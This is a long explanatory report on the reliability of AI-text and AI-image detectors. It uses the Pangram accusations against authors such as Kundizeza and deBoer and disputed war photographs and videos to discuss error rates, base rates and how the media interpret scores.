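*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) explains that Pangram divides a text into segments, estimates the probability that AI wrote each one, and combines the results into an overall label and a confidence level. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), the essayist Freddie deBoer writes that the percentage users see is the portion of the text that Pangram suspects AI wrote, and that a note appears underneath when its confidence is high. He has never seen a note saying that confidence is low. A "100% AI" result without the note should therefore count for less than one with it, but readers would have to know that a missing note means Pangram is less confident.

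The Week reported the 78% correctly, as a share. In a novel of 80,000 words it would come to about 62,000 words.

Pangram attributed 78% of *Shy Girl* to AI. DeBoer writes that a great many people mistake Pangram's percentage for its certainty. Someone who did so here would think there was a 22% chance that AI wrote none of the book, which sounds like reasonable doubt. But for AI to have written none of it, Pangram would have to be wrong about most of the book, so this mistake makes the evidence look weaker than it is.

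Others treated the score as a finding about the author. Kayleigh Donaldson, writing on the blog Pajiba, predicted that more "authors" would be "exposed as users of the plagiarism machine", but a percentage of text can't establish what a person did. The Times, as quoted by The Week, made a claim about the book instead, calling *Shy Girl* apparently the first novel from a major publisher to be pulled "over evidence of AI use".

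Even when read as a share of the text, 78% is less exact than it looks. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) cautions that Pangram's percentages are the detector's outputs, not independently verified proportions. Checking the figure would require a record of how each passage was written, and neither Hachette nor Ballard has published one.

### The Caine Prize

On October 6, 2026, the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing for his short story "The Blue Fighter" (Brittle Paper, *Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza on Weathering the AI Controversy*, 2026). The story is about a father who quits his job and spends the family's money on exotic fish during Zimbabwe's economic collapse. Five days after the award, the journalist Vauhini Vara argued in The Atlantic that the story seemed to be AI-generated.

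Vara reported that Pangram had flagged almost the entire story. The BBC's *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story* (2026) describes the other evidence she gave in a radio interview. Pangram rated every earlier Caine Prize-winning story she tested as 100% human, along with a story Kundizeza wrote in 2021. She thought Kundizeza's two stories differed so much in tone that different people might have written them. She also noticed many metaphors and "not X, but Y" sentences, both of which she considers common in AI prose.

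The clean results for earlier winners add little to larger tests. The Atlantic later gave the number of those winners as 25, and 25 clean results are compatible with a false positive rate as high as 11%. The 2021 story is more useful because it shows that Pangram doesn't flag everything Kundizeza writes, but it can't show how the detector scores a style he adopted later. The stylistic signs may not be fully independent of the score, since a detector probably responds to some of the same habits.

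Kundizeza replied on X, "For the avoidance of doubt, I wrote The Blue Fighter." He said that writers can change style and improve over five years, and that he could document the story's history. He had got the idea from a poem by Vangile Gantsho about her father's obsession with building fish tanks, and combined it with memories of his own father, an accountant who left his job to grow tomatoes. This account of the plot's origin is specific and plausible, but it doesn't establish who wrote the sentences.

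Ellah Wakatama, who chairs the prize's board, said she heard about the allegation on a Friday and the article appeared that Sunday. She didn't object to checking entries with AI, but objected to making the result a "final arbiter" and wished the magazine had also done a human investigation.

The Caine Prize then reviewed the case and announced on November 11 that the award stood. Its reviewers had interviewed Kundizeza, the judges and The Shallow Tales Review, which first published the story, and an independent digital forensics investigator had analyzed the metadata of his drafts. They found four Word documents representing "up to 27 hours" of work, and a writing process that ran from April to June 2025. They found no evidence that generative AI had produced the story.

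That is evidence in Kundizeza's favor, because pasting a finished story from a chatbot takes minutes. But metadata records files and times, so it can't show where the words came from. The published statement doesn't describe what changed between drafts, which would be more informative than the number of hours. The public evidence doesn't settle whether Pangram made a kind of mistake that its developers say is very rare or AI contributed in a way that the interviews and drafts didn't reveal.

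News reports made both the score and the review sound more definite. Vara wrote "almost the entire story", while the BBC wrote "entirely AI generated". The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Zimbabwe’s Caine Prize winner rejects claim he used AI* (2026), reported that Pangram had flagged everything except a quoted excerpt from another author's poem. A Deutsche Welle report, published by allAfrica as *Author Simbarashe Kundizeza Cleared of AI Allegations* (2026), changed the review's "no evidence" to "cleared". Reports also made the Adelphi ruling sound more definite, although the Caine Prize review, unlike that ruling, had examined the question of authorship.

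Kundizeza still holds the prize, and the board considers the matter closed. NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), published on December 5, reports that The Atlantic defends its article by saying that Pangram, one of the most accurate detectors, scored his story almost 100% AI and all previous winners human, so raising the possibility that Pangram was right was in the public interest. Kundizeza says that some people are "holding on to that Pangram" result, and that for them a shadow will always remain over his work. From 2027, publishers and shortlisted writers will have to sign declarations about AI, and the prize will publish a process for handling concerns.

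### How often Pangram is wrong

The Atlantic's defense depends on Pangram's error rate. *Pangram 4 Technical Report* (Glickenhaus, Thai and colleagues, 2026), written by Pangram's own staff, gives a false positive rate of 0.0041%, which The Decoder calculates as about one wrong flag per 24,000 human-written documents in *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. The report gives a false negative rate, the share of AI texts the detector misses, of 0.34%.

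Glickenhaus and colleagues also report an AUC, the measure used in the lie-detector study, of 0.9916. That doesn't fit their other two figures, because a detector that catches 99.66% of AI texts while flagging 0.0041% of human ones must have an AUC of at least 0.9965. The 0.9916 presumably comes from a different set of texts or a different score, even though all three figures appear in the same sentence.

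The best-known outside test is by Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, a University of Chicago working paper. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and 1,000 excerpts from novels. They had four AI models write matching passages of similar length and ran everything through four detectors. Pangram flagged none of the human-written novel excerpts and missed none of the AI-written ones. Its highest false positive rate in any genre was 0.75%, for restaurant reviews, which are short.

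This test favors the detector in two ways. First, Jabarian and Imas set a separate threshold for each genre, choosing the one that best separated human from AI writing in the same texts they used to report results. Pangram's threshold was 1.0000 for novels and 0.0021 for restaurant reviews, so a score of 0.5 would count as human for a novel and as AI for a review. They chose thresholds this way to give every detector its best chance, and Pangram's results were similar with fixed thresholds. Second, the novels came from Project Gutenberg, a free library of mostly old books, so they don't closely resemble a story from 2025.

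Other researchers have tested Pangram in separate projects. *Synthetic Sources?* (2026) ran 200 human and 200 AI texts through it, and it classified all 400 correctly. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested Pangram 4 on a random sample of 20,100 web pages from a control period that the paper treats as free of AI text, and Pangram flagged two. In a November test, *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) found that version 4.1 flagged 0.00% of fully human documents and 96.7% of fully AI-written ones.

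A small test with no false positives doesn't rule out a false positive rate many times higher than 0.0041%. The last column gives the highest rate compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Test | Human-written texts | Flagged | Rate could be as high as |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Atlantic's earlier Caine winners | 25 | 0 | 11% |
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 200 | 0 | 1.5% |
| Jabarian and Imas, novel excerpts | 1,000 | 0 | 0.3% |
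| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | 20,100 | 2 | 0.03% |

Together these results make it very likely that Pangram rarely flags ordinary human prose. But none of them measures how often it flags human-written literary fiction from 2025, whose authors may have picked up habits from AI prose. Oelze suggested the same about students at Adelphi.

The tests also compare wholly human texts with wholly AI-written ones, but many authors work somewhere in between. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* tested published abstracts and found that Pangram flagged none of the originals from 2013–15 but most of the lightly AI-edited versions. An author who wrote every paragraph and then had a chatbot polish them could honestly deny that AI wrote the story and still get a very high score.

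### One author and thousands

The difference between a false positive rate of 0.0041% and one of 0.1% matters because accused authors may have been very unlikely to use AI in the first place. The table shows the chance that AI wrote a hypothetical prizewinning story that Pangram labels as AI-written, if Pangram catches 97% of AI-written stories. This chance depends on the false positive rate and on how likely AI use was before the scan.

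| False positive rate | 1 in 1,000 beforehand | 1 in 100 beforehand | 1 in 10 beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0041% | 96% | 99.6% | 99.96% |
| 0.1% | 49% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 49% | 92% |

At the company's false positive rate, the score is very strong evidence in every column, but dated drafts can still lower the probability of AI use. Suppose someone who wrote the story is 18 times as likely to have such drafts as someone who copied it from a chatbot. If the chance of AI use was 1 in 100 before the score and the drafts were considered, the drafts reduce the probability from 99.6% to 93% at the company's rate, and from 91% to 35% at a rate of 0.1%. Two people who agree about the drafts could therefore reach opposite conclusions because they trust different error rates.

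People who quote Pangram's false positive rate often leave out that it applies only to human-written texts. The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports the claim without this condition, as misidentifying AI use in one of 24,000 "cases". VeryFinePrint (2026), who runs an online community for romance books, cites a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 in *Scanning for Pangram errors* and says that if Pangram flags a text, there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person wrote it. This is the transposed conditional again. At that false positive rate, if AI wrote one story in 100, about one flag in 100 would be wrong. The mistake matters less in that community because it is receiving so many AI books.

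Advertised accuracy is an even less useful figure. In May, Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, ran a story by the Trinidadian writer Jamir Nazir through Pangram. The story was a regional winner in the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, chosen from 7,806 entries. Boing Boing's *Granta published a likely AI-written story as a prize finalist* (2026) reports the result as "100% red flags" and says Pangram claims 99% accuracy. If the organizers scanned every entry with a detector that was wrong about 1% of human texts, it would flag up to 78 human-written entries. At the false positive rate in Pangram's technical report, the expected number is 0.3.

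When AI use is rare, the flags from a scan of this kind can be mostly false positives, depending on the detector's error rate. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) ran Pangram on 32,516 reports by stock analysts from 2023 and 2024, and it put 29 in the top category of fully AI-generated or AI-assisted. At a false positive rate of 0.0041%, only one or two of the 29 would be wrong. At 0.1%, false positives alone would account for all of them. Even if every flag was a mistake, Pangram wrongly flagged fewer than one report in 1,000.

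Mass scanning of authors would produce mostly correct accusations and, eventually, a few false ones against people who can't prove their innocence with statistics. A critic who has scanned 50,000 human-written stories should expect about two false flags. The critic can't quote the company's rate of 1 in 24,000 as the chance of error for a flagged author, because they searched through 50,000 authors to find one. Vara's scan was much smaller. Across 26 human-written stories, the chance of any false flag would be about 0.1% at the company's rate, but 23% if the true rate were 1%.

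### Bender's objections

Two weeks after the award, the linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Pangram is not an oracle*, objected to journalists and publishers calling Pangram "accurate" as though that settled what a score on one text meant. She pointed out that accuracy depends on the mix of test texts, and that a program can avoid one kind of error by always giving the same answer, like the software described earlier that called every essay "human". She also complained that some case studies on Pangram's website report only misses and others report only false accusations.

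She is right about accuracy. The complaint about one-sided case studies is weaker, because the company's technical report gives both error rates, and Jabarian and Imas also measured both.

Bender is especially suspicious of a case study in which Pangram reported zero false positives on 25,996 human-written student essays. She notes that perfect results usually mean something is wrong with the test, such as test data that leaked into the training data. Leakage is a reasonable worry with a public collection of essays, but zero false positives isn't surprising here. At a false positive rate of 0.0041%, we would expect about one wrong flag, and the chance of getting none is 34%.

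Her strongest objection is to a page on the company's site headlined "AI is Writing Prize-Winning Fiction", whose only evidence is Pangram's own scores. Readers can't check these scores against known authorship, as they could with essays written before chatbots, so the page isn't evidence that the detector is accurate. According to NPR, the Commonwealth Foundation's review found the allegations against Nazir unfounded. Journalists who reported the score were sometimes more careful than Pangram's headline. Literary Hub, for example, titled its article *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI*.

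An average error rate can also be misleading for an unusual text, and people may disagree about which average applies. For "The Blue Fighter", it could be the rate for all documents, for literary fiction or for stories by Zimbabwean writers. Doctors face this problem when they apply a test's published error rate to a patient with a rare condition. They still find the test useful, but they look for the most similar group with enough data and then run a different kind of test. Similarly, the journalist who audited Pangram for Indicator was relatively impressed by how well it withstood his attempts to fool it, but worried that people treat its results as an oracle when they should be one part of a broader investigation.

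### DeBoer's essay inside an essay

DeBoer's objection starts from a false accusation against him. In July, someone claimed that he had used AI in an essay from about a year earlier, and pointed to a passage of about 300 words on the writer Ta-Nehisi Coates. Pangram scored the passage as 100% AI with high confidence. DeBoer says that AI has neither written nor edited anything he publishes. He bought a license and submitted the complete essay of about 5,000 words, and Pangram scored it as 100% human, again with high confidence. When he cut the flagged passage into smaller pieces, Pangram labeled some of them 100% human.

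If these percentages measured the share of text written by AI, an essay with 300 AI-written words out of 5,000 should score about 6%. So at least one of the two results is wrong, and if deBoer wrote the essay himself, as he says, it is the one used to accuse him.

Pangram's score for a passage evidently depends partly on the text around it. In further experiments, deBoer put AI-written text inside human text and got a score of 100% human, then did the reverse and got 100% AI. Using context is reasonable in itself, because the other 4,700 words are evidence about who wrote the 300, and a person judging an odd paragraph would also compare it with the rest of the essay. The two labels of "high confidence" are harder to justify, because a tool whose answer changes so easily should have reported lower confidence for the short extract.

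DeBoer also observes that a suspicious number of Pangram's results are exactly 0% or 100%, although much published AI writing is probably a mixture. If the detector tends to classify a passage the same way as those around it, it will score some mixed texts as entirely human or entirely AI, which makes the percentage a less reliable measure of how much AI wrote. The 78% score for *Shy Girl* is therefore a poor guide to which pages AI wrote, even if it wrote a large part of the book.

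The experiment is less informative about a complete work, because the accuser tested one passage from a long essay, whereas Vara tested a whole short story. A prolific blogger's accusers also have many passages to test. A thousand essays of 5,000 words contain about 16,000 separate passages of 300 words. At a false positive rate of 0.02%, which Pangram's report gives for much shorter texts, the detector would wrongly flag about three of those passages, and an opponent could use any one of them as evidence.

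DeBoer wrote passages himself that Pangram labeled as AI. Unlike the tests in the table, his was meant to trigger false positives, so it doesn't show how often authors trigger them by accident.

### The claim of bias against African writers

Many African writers saw the accusation against Kundizeza as discrimination. The Nigerian magazine founder Wale Lawal called Vara's article racist, and the Zimbabwean novelist Joe Ruzvidzo spoke of "literary stop-and-frisk". Wakatama told the BBC that she didn't want the work of black writers to become the "testing ground" for a tool that was "still rough and ready". Kundizeza told the Associated Press that AI is known to be biased against people like him.

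One version of the claim is that the software makes more mistakes on African writers' prose. Detectors in 2023 wrongly flagged many essays by non-native English speakers, but Pangram was not among them, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. Vara cited a recent paper in which researchers at the Free University of Brussels found that Pangram and two other detectors wrongly flagged no English texts by non-native speakers. They recommend using these tools only as "an initial flag for further investigation".

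A blogger who writes as Cremieux ran a more direct test. Jack Whitcomb (2026) describes how it began in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*. Timi Olagunju had argued in the Pan African Review that detectors are biased against African writers because their education encouraged careful, grammatical English. Pangram scored his article as 100% AI. If that style were the cause, the detector should also flag articles the magazine published before AI writing was common. Cremieux tested 150 of the magazine's articles from before 2024, and Pangram flagged none. The share of flagged articles rose in 2024 and much further in 2025 and 2026.

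Zero false positives in 150 articles rules out a rate much above 2% for writers in this magazine, which is enough to reject the idea that Pangram routinely mistakes formal African English for AI. The true rate could still be 0.5%, which would be over a hundred times the company's average. The old articles might have been in Pangram's training data, labeled as human. Spero told Cremieux that they weren't, but no one outside the company has verified this. The articles also don't show how Pangram handles fiction.

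The other version of the claim is about who gets checked, which testing the software can't settle. Suppose 10% of the authors in each of two groups of 500 used AI, and critics with a perfect detector scan everyone in the first group but only 50 people in the second. They would expose 50 authors in the first group and five in the second. Every accusation would be true, but the public would get the false impression that the first group used AI ten times as often.

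NPR notes that all the authors accused in the year's literary-prize scandals were nonwhite. Besides Kundizeza and Nazir, they included the Haitian-Canadian novelist Thélyson Orélien. The organizers of the Prix Goncourt dropped Orélien's book from their longlist after an investigation, though Orélien denied using AI. Vara's comparison with earlier winners doesn't address whether this pattern comes from AI use or from the choice of whom to scan, since the Caine Prize is for African writing. Scanning the recent winners of many prizes in several countries, and publishing all the results, would help to answer that question.

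Critics have also run prize judges' own writing through the detector. Pangram labeled a Commonwealth judge's blurb for Nazir's story "AI-assisted", according to Global Voices' *The serpent in the code* (2026). That label is separate from "AI-generated" and, like the score for the Colombian court's own order, is not evidence about who wrote the disputed text.

### "These detectors are bogus"

Dismissing every score because some detectors are bad is the opposite mistake to treating a score as proof. In September, the investor David Sacks posted a long message on X that Pangram scored as entirely AI-generated, and he replied that AI detectors are bogus. In *Interpreting Pangram*, Armin Ronacher (2026) suggests a more sympathetic explanation than that Sacks was lying. People who use a language model as a writing assistant often find that Pangram labels the result 100% AI, even though the ideas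 are theirs and the text doesn't feel machine-written to them.

How the company trains its detector may explain this. As Ronacher summarizes it, the developers start with human-written texts, then have a language model write new ones on the same topics and partially edit the originals. The detector learns to recognize the resulting wording, but it has no information about whose argument the text contains. Someone in this position could say, "I dictated the points and a chatbot wrote them up." That would be compatible with the score and would let readers decide whether they mind. Someone who says "Detectors are bogus" is asking readers to ignore evidence that is right far more often than it is wrong.

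Wakatama made a similar mistake when she told the BBC that Pangram was "not yet tested". By October 2026 several groups of researchers had tested it. The prize's later statement, that detection tools alone aren't a reliable basis for determining authorship, is much easier to defend because of the word "alone". Indicator mentions a widely cited 2023 study that found 14 detectors "neither accurate nor reliable", but Pangram was not among them, so the study isn't a reason to dismiss a Pangram score.

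Some reports of false positives also turn out to be mistaken when someone checks them. Whitcomb describes a researcher who wrote on X that Pangram scored her papers from 2016 and earlier as 100% AI. Another user found an abstract of hers, about 200 words long, that did get this score, but Whitcomb indicates that it did not date from before AI. A false positive is convincing only if the critic supplies the exact text and proof of its date. Whitcomb's own test meets part of that standard. He ran two novels that he had written years before ChatGPT, about 70,000 words in all, along with some newer blog posts, and Pangram flagged nothing. Because the novels were unpublished, the company couldn't have trained the detector on them, though he concedes that one writer's style is a small sample.

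A second detector may not help an accused author much either. The researchers who studied American newspapers ran GPTZero on 500 articles that Pangram had labeled AI, and it labeled 108 of them human. On another 500 that Pangram had labeled human, GPTZero disagreed about only 10. Pangram may have wrongly flagged many of the 108, or GPTZero may have missed them. Either way, an author whom Pangram flags can expect GPTZero to label the work human about a fifth of the time.

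Records of the writing process are better evidence than detector scores. The Bookseller's *Author denies allegations she used AI to write book* (2026) reports that in November the novelist Kathryn O'Connor Mertens, whose agent had reportedly dropped her novel *Wild Horse Country*, denied using AI and said she had drafts, handwritten notes and research to prove it. Friedman reports that some publishers use detector results to start a conversation with an author about AI, partly because an outside score feels less like a personal accusation. An editor who does this before publication can ask for such records while the author still has them and before anyone's reputation is at stake.

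Some writers now run their own work through Pangram before publication. Alex Kirshner of Slate, quoted in The Week, does this and has rewritten his own sentences to avoid being flagged. If this becomes common, editors will learn less from a clean score, because someone who pasted text from a chatbot can also revise it until the flag disappears.

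## Image detectors and photographs from war

Journalists also use detectors to check photographs and videos. They usually have a copy of the photograph that has already been shrunk, compressed or blurred, and each of these changes can affect the detector's score.

### The photograph of October 2023

In October 2023, days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli government posted a photograph of what it said was the burned body of a baby. The American commentator Ben Shapiro shared it. Later that day Jackson Hinkle, who had more than half a million Twitter followers, posted a screenshot of Shapiro's tweet with a screenshot from AI or Not, a free online detector that had labeled the photograph AI-generated. The technology news site 404 Media ran the image through the detector and got the same label. According to The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023), one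 post with an AI or Not screenshot had more than 21 million views before it disappeared.

People had some reason to distrust the source. Israel and President Biden had said that Hamas beheaded 40 babies, and the White House had since withdrawn the statement. But an unsupported claim about other deaths is only weak evidence that AI made this photograph.

Hany Farid, a Berkeley professor who specializes in manipulated images, found no sign of AI. He pointed to a table leg and a screw, because image generators at the time usually got straight lines and regular shapes wrong. The shadows of a man's fingers, a white sheet and what seemed to be a gurney were all consistent with a single light above. Farid's own classifiers labeled the image real, and so did four other tools that 404 Media's reporter tried.

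Farid would not say what the photograph showed or when it was taken. "You would have to talk to a coroner," he told 404 Media. His finding did not confirm Israel's caption, and a finding that the image was AI-generated would not have shown that no children had died.

The company behind AI or Not later changed its result to "inconclusive". In a statement quoted in Logically Facts' *Generative AI and misinformation on the Israel-Hamas digital frontline*, it said that someone had compressed the photograph and blurred a name tag. The company also said it had refined the detector. Its chief executive, Anatoly Kvitnitsky, told the Times that the team had asked itself, "are we causing more confusion, more chaos?"

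AI or Not's other results also cast doubt on its verdict. The Israeli tweet contained two other photographs, one showing the same body from another angle, and the detector labeled both real when 404 Media's reporter tested them. Faking one view of a body and photographing the other would make little sense. The viral screenshot showed only the result for the flagged picture. If a detector wrongly flags 10% of real images and its errors are independent, it has a 27% chance of flagging at least one of three real photographs.

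Farid put the accuracy of such tools at 90% at best. If that means they flag 90% of AI-generated images and 10% of real photographs, a flag multiplies the odds that an image is AI-generated by nine. Researchers had found few AI fakes from the war at that point. If AI had made one in 50 of the images people were checking, about 16% of the flagged images would have been AI-generated.

Another tool scored a genuine New York Times photograph of a Palestinian journalist killed in Gaza as 52% "artificial." A calibrated 52% is barely different from a coin toss, but because it is above 50%, someone could post it as a finding that the photograph was fake, or post the remaining 48% in the photograph's defense.

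### Why a copy scores differently

A detector learns to separate real from generated images partly by the faint traces that generators leave in the pixels. Compression discards fine detail and adds its own patterns. A screenshot redraws the image at a new size, and blurring produces the smooth areas that generators also tend to produce. If the detector's training images had not been through the same processing, it may misclassify the image.

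*Must You See Fakes to Catch Fakes?* (2026) measured the effect of WebP, a common web image format, on one detection method. Compressing real images raised their average "AI" score by 0.9 standard deviations with one version of the software and 1.1 with another, where a standard deviation is the typical spread of scores among unprocessed real images. The scores of generated images hardly changed. If real images' scores follow a bell curve and the developers set the threshold so that 1% of unprocessed real images are above it, they could truthfully advertise a 1% false-positive rate, but about 8% of compressed real images would be above the threshold in the first version and 11% in the second.

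Subtracting the shift measured on real images from every score reduced the problem, but it also lowered the scores of compressed fakes by roughly a standard deviation, which makes them easier to miss.

Detectors can also mistake fakes for real images. *Déjà VAE* (2026) found that shrinking and re-saving an image, or blurring it slightly, lowered trained detectors' performance by 19–27 points, and warned that people could use this to evade them. For the Reuters Institute's guide for journalists, *Spotting the deepfakes in this year of elections*, researchers tested a well-known fake video of Barack Obama. After they lowered the resolution and cut off the end, a detection tool called it "not a deepfake". In September 2023, the investigative outlet Bellingcat found that AI or Not struggled to recognize compressed AI images. A month later, the tool wrongly flagged a compressed real image as AI-generated.

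A detector's displayed confidence doesn't reliably fall when an image is unlike its training data. A detector that uses a sigmoid function turns any raw output into a percentage, whatever the image. Suppose a real photograph has a raw output of −1, which the screen shows as 27% AI. If compression adds 3 to the raw output, the screen shows 88% AI. The detector now appears more confident, although the compressed image is worse evidence. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that ordinary image classifiers were generally more confident relative to their accuracy on unfamiliar inputs, though the effect was much smaller for some newer models. That study didn't test AI detectors.

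Developers can adjust a detector for a known change in the images it tests. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) traces many missed fakes to a threshold that no longer suits the images being tested, and improves the results by adjusting the raw outputs with a single fitted number. This requires sample images of the new kind, which a newsroom with one screenshot from a messaging app doesn't have.

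Sellers' accuracy figures often come from cleaner images than those shared on social media. *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild* (Konstantinidou and Papadopoulou, 2025) found that detectors did exceptionally well on controlled test collections but struggled with pictures from social media. More realistic tests now exist. For *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), researchers sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-generated images through services such as WhatsApp, Telegram and X two to six times each, and also photographed images from screens.

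### The café video and 96.9%

In March 2026, during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel, a rumor spread that an Iranian strike had killed the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu. People claimed to see six fingers on his hand in a press conference. On March 15 he posted a video from a coffee shop in which he held up both hands to the camera. Someone ran it through Hive, the detector that had been right about every image in Farooq and de Vreese's experiment. Hive rated the video as likely to be AI-generated, with a probability of 96.9%.

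The video was real. *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* (Tuquero, 2026), an article for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes how reporters established this. The coffee shop had posted its own pictures of the visit, and its beams and shelves matched a video of the interior from September 2025. Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of manipulation. Two Northwestern University researchers got mixed results from their analysis, but showed that a screen in the shop displayed a date in 2026, not 2024 as skeptics had claimed.

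People changed the score's meaning as they repeated it. In *What's real anymore?*, Chopra (2026) reports for the news agency AFP that the tool labeled the video "96.9 percent AI-generated", which sounds like a percentage of the footage. Users on X cited the result as proof that Netanyahu was dead, but even a correct detection of AI wouldn't have shown that, because a living politician's staff can use AI to edit a video. Another user posted that his new video had a 78.9% chance of being AI-generated, according to IBTimes UK's *Where Is Netanyahu?* (2026).

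If Hive's developers had calibrated the score on equal numbers of real and fake videos, 96.9% would mean odds of 31 to 1 that a video from such a mix was fake. Someone who had put the chance of Israel releasing a fake video at 1% should then have raised that estimate to about 24%. The coffee shop's pictures would then have lowered it.

In *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*, a report for the media-monitoring company NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) suggest that a filter or light edit blurred the background and triggered the detector. They also tested five tools on 15 authentic photographs related to the war, a lightly retouched copy of each, and a copy of each that they had drastically altered with AI, for example by adding a missile strike. They counted an image as flagged if it scored 50% or more.

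| Detector | Real photos flagged, of 15 | Lightly retouched, of 15 | Drastically altered, of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Blachez and colleagues report Hive's last result as both nine images and 73%, which would be 11 images. The sample is small, and even zero errors in 15 images is compatible with a false positive rate of up to 18%. Still, the differences between the tools matter to anyone quoting a score. A flag from ScamAI only doubled the odds that a photograph was drastically altered, because the tool flagged 12 altered pictures and six real ones. A clean result from Sightengine reduced those odds by only a third, because the tool cleared ten of the 15 altered pictures.

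The five tools wrongly flagged real photographs ten times, and six of those errors came from ScamAI. Between six and ten of the 15 real photographs therefore got an "AI" verdict from at least one tool. Someone who wants to discredit a real war photograph has a good chance of finding a detector that labels it "AI".

The middle column is harder to score. Blachez and colleagues had asked AI tools to improve the lighting and blur the background, so a detector that flagged the result had correctly detected AI editing. The flag did not mean that the scene was invented. The same confusion arose over an AI watermark in a photograph of the American congressman Ro Khanna watching football with his father. Lead Stories' *AI Watermark in Ro Khanna Football Photo Was Caused by Privacy Blurring* (2026) found that the watermark came from edits to protect the family's privacy.

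### A doctored photograph that most detectors cleared

A clear recent case of the opposite error comes from an arrest in Minneapolis. In January 2026 the White House posted a photograph of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong in tears as an agent led her away. Less than an hour earlier, the homeland security secretary, Kristi Noem, had posted the same scene with Levy Armstrong looking composed. A spokesperson replied, "The memes will continue," and the White House didn't dispute that the picture was doctored.

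Thompson reported in *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?*, for The New York Times, that most detectors judged an altered picture real. The newspaper ran more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen detectors and chatbots, and found them better at recognizing real images than fake ones. In its own tests, most also missed AI alterations to real photographs. Most of the pixels in such a picture come from a camera, so a tool that judges the whole image may reasonably find it mostly real and miss the altered part.

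The Intercept's *Google’s AI Detection Tool Can’t Decide* (2026) describes how Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave reporters three different answers about the same image. The reporters had asked it to look for SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI. Gemini first reported the watermark, and The Intercept published a story on that basis. Hours later, Gemini called the image "an authentic photograph" without mentioning SynthID. On the third attempt, it said that Google's AI had not made the image but that other companies' tools might have.

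The last two answers are very different, because an image without the watermark could still be a fake made with another company's software, whereas "authentic" ruled out any fake. Gemini gave all three answers confidently, and the reporters had no other way to check the watermark. They had better evidence in Noem's version and from Levy Armstrong's lawyer, who was at the arrest and said that Levy Armstrong had not cried.

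A positive watermark result can also be wrong. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that Google's tool had labeled five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the people who posted them denied it. Google then updated the tool.

### The liar's dividend

People can deny real evidence more easily when the public knows that convincing fakes exist, an advantage researchers call the "liar's dividend". A politician caught on video can call it a deepfake, and a supporter of an army can dismiss pictures of its victims. During the Iran war, Donald Trump wrote that images of burning buildings and ships were "FAKE NEWS, generated by AI". Some such images were fake, which makes the blanket denial more useful to anyone who wants to dismiss a real one.

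People who deny that a war photograph is real can cite a detector score, and some now invent technical evidence. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) examines photographs that Erfan Kouchari took after a strike in Tehran on March 1. A user on X posted "heatmaps" of them as signs of AI, but specialists who saw the heatmaps thought they were not genuine forensic output. Another photographer, Hamid Vakili, had recorded the same scene seconds later from a different position. Kouchari posted his original files beside the edited ones and wrote that even raw photos would not convince his accusers.

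In another case, an account calling itself a research institute analyzed a New York Times photograph of a crowd in Tehran and declared it fabricated. The analysis used a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the buttons around the picture, so it measured the screenshot's compression. The thread got more than 600,000 views.

These examples don't show how many readers such denials persuade. The political scientists Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the effect of such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, published in 2024. Participants learned of real scandals involving politicians and then saw invented responses. Politicians who called the story misinformation kept more support than those who apologized or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but largely failed against video.

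The result on video is reassuring, but AI video has become much more convincing since the experiments were run. The experiments also tested only a politician's word, with no detector score to support it. A screenshot showing "96.9%" might give people a reason to disbelieve a video they have watched. Researchers could test this directly by showing participants a real video with and without such a screenshot.

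### How newsrooms use the scores

EBU Spotlight (2026), a verification service of Europe's public broadcasters, says the technology companies' detectors can be a first check but don't replace traditional verification. It lists each tool's limits. Google's detector missed an AI image when someone photographed it on a screen, and a Reuters test found that Meta's missed some of the company's own AI images after cropping. A journalist who gets a negative result should therefore report only that the tool found no watermark, not that the picture is real.

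A fact-check by the German broadcaster DW shows one way to report a positive result. It examined a supposed satellite image of a burning gas plant in Qatar and first gave the stronger evidence that the image was AI-generated, including a visible Gemini watermark and smoke that looked wrong for a view from orbit. It then reported that a tool had flagged the image as "likely AI-generated with 73% confidence", and warned in the next sentence about false positives. Readers could ignore the 73% and still reach the same conclusion. The report would have been even clearer if it had explained whether the percentage was a probability and whether the tool had analyzed the original file or a copy.

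Most of the other checks concern the source, the place, the time and other footage. PolitiFact (2026) suggests comparing an image with known pictures and asking whether witnesses would have documented such a large event. AFP (2026) used several of these methods on a photograph of an American pilot in Kuwait who seemed to have four fingers on each hand. The picture contained Google's watermark. But a video of the same scene had been circulating since March 2, satellite images confirmed the location, and reports that day described Kuwait shooting down three American planes by mistake. AFP also found an earlier, blurry copy on Telegram that AI tools rated as real. Someone had apparently used AI to sharpen a genuine picture, so calling it either "real" or "fake" would have misled readers.

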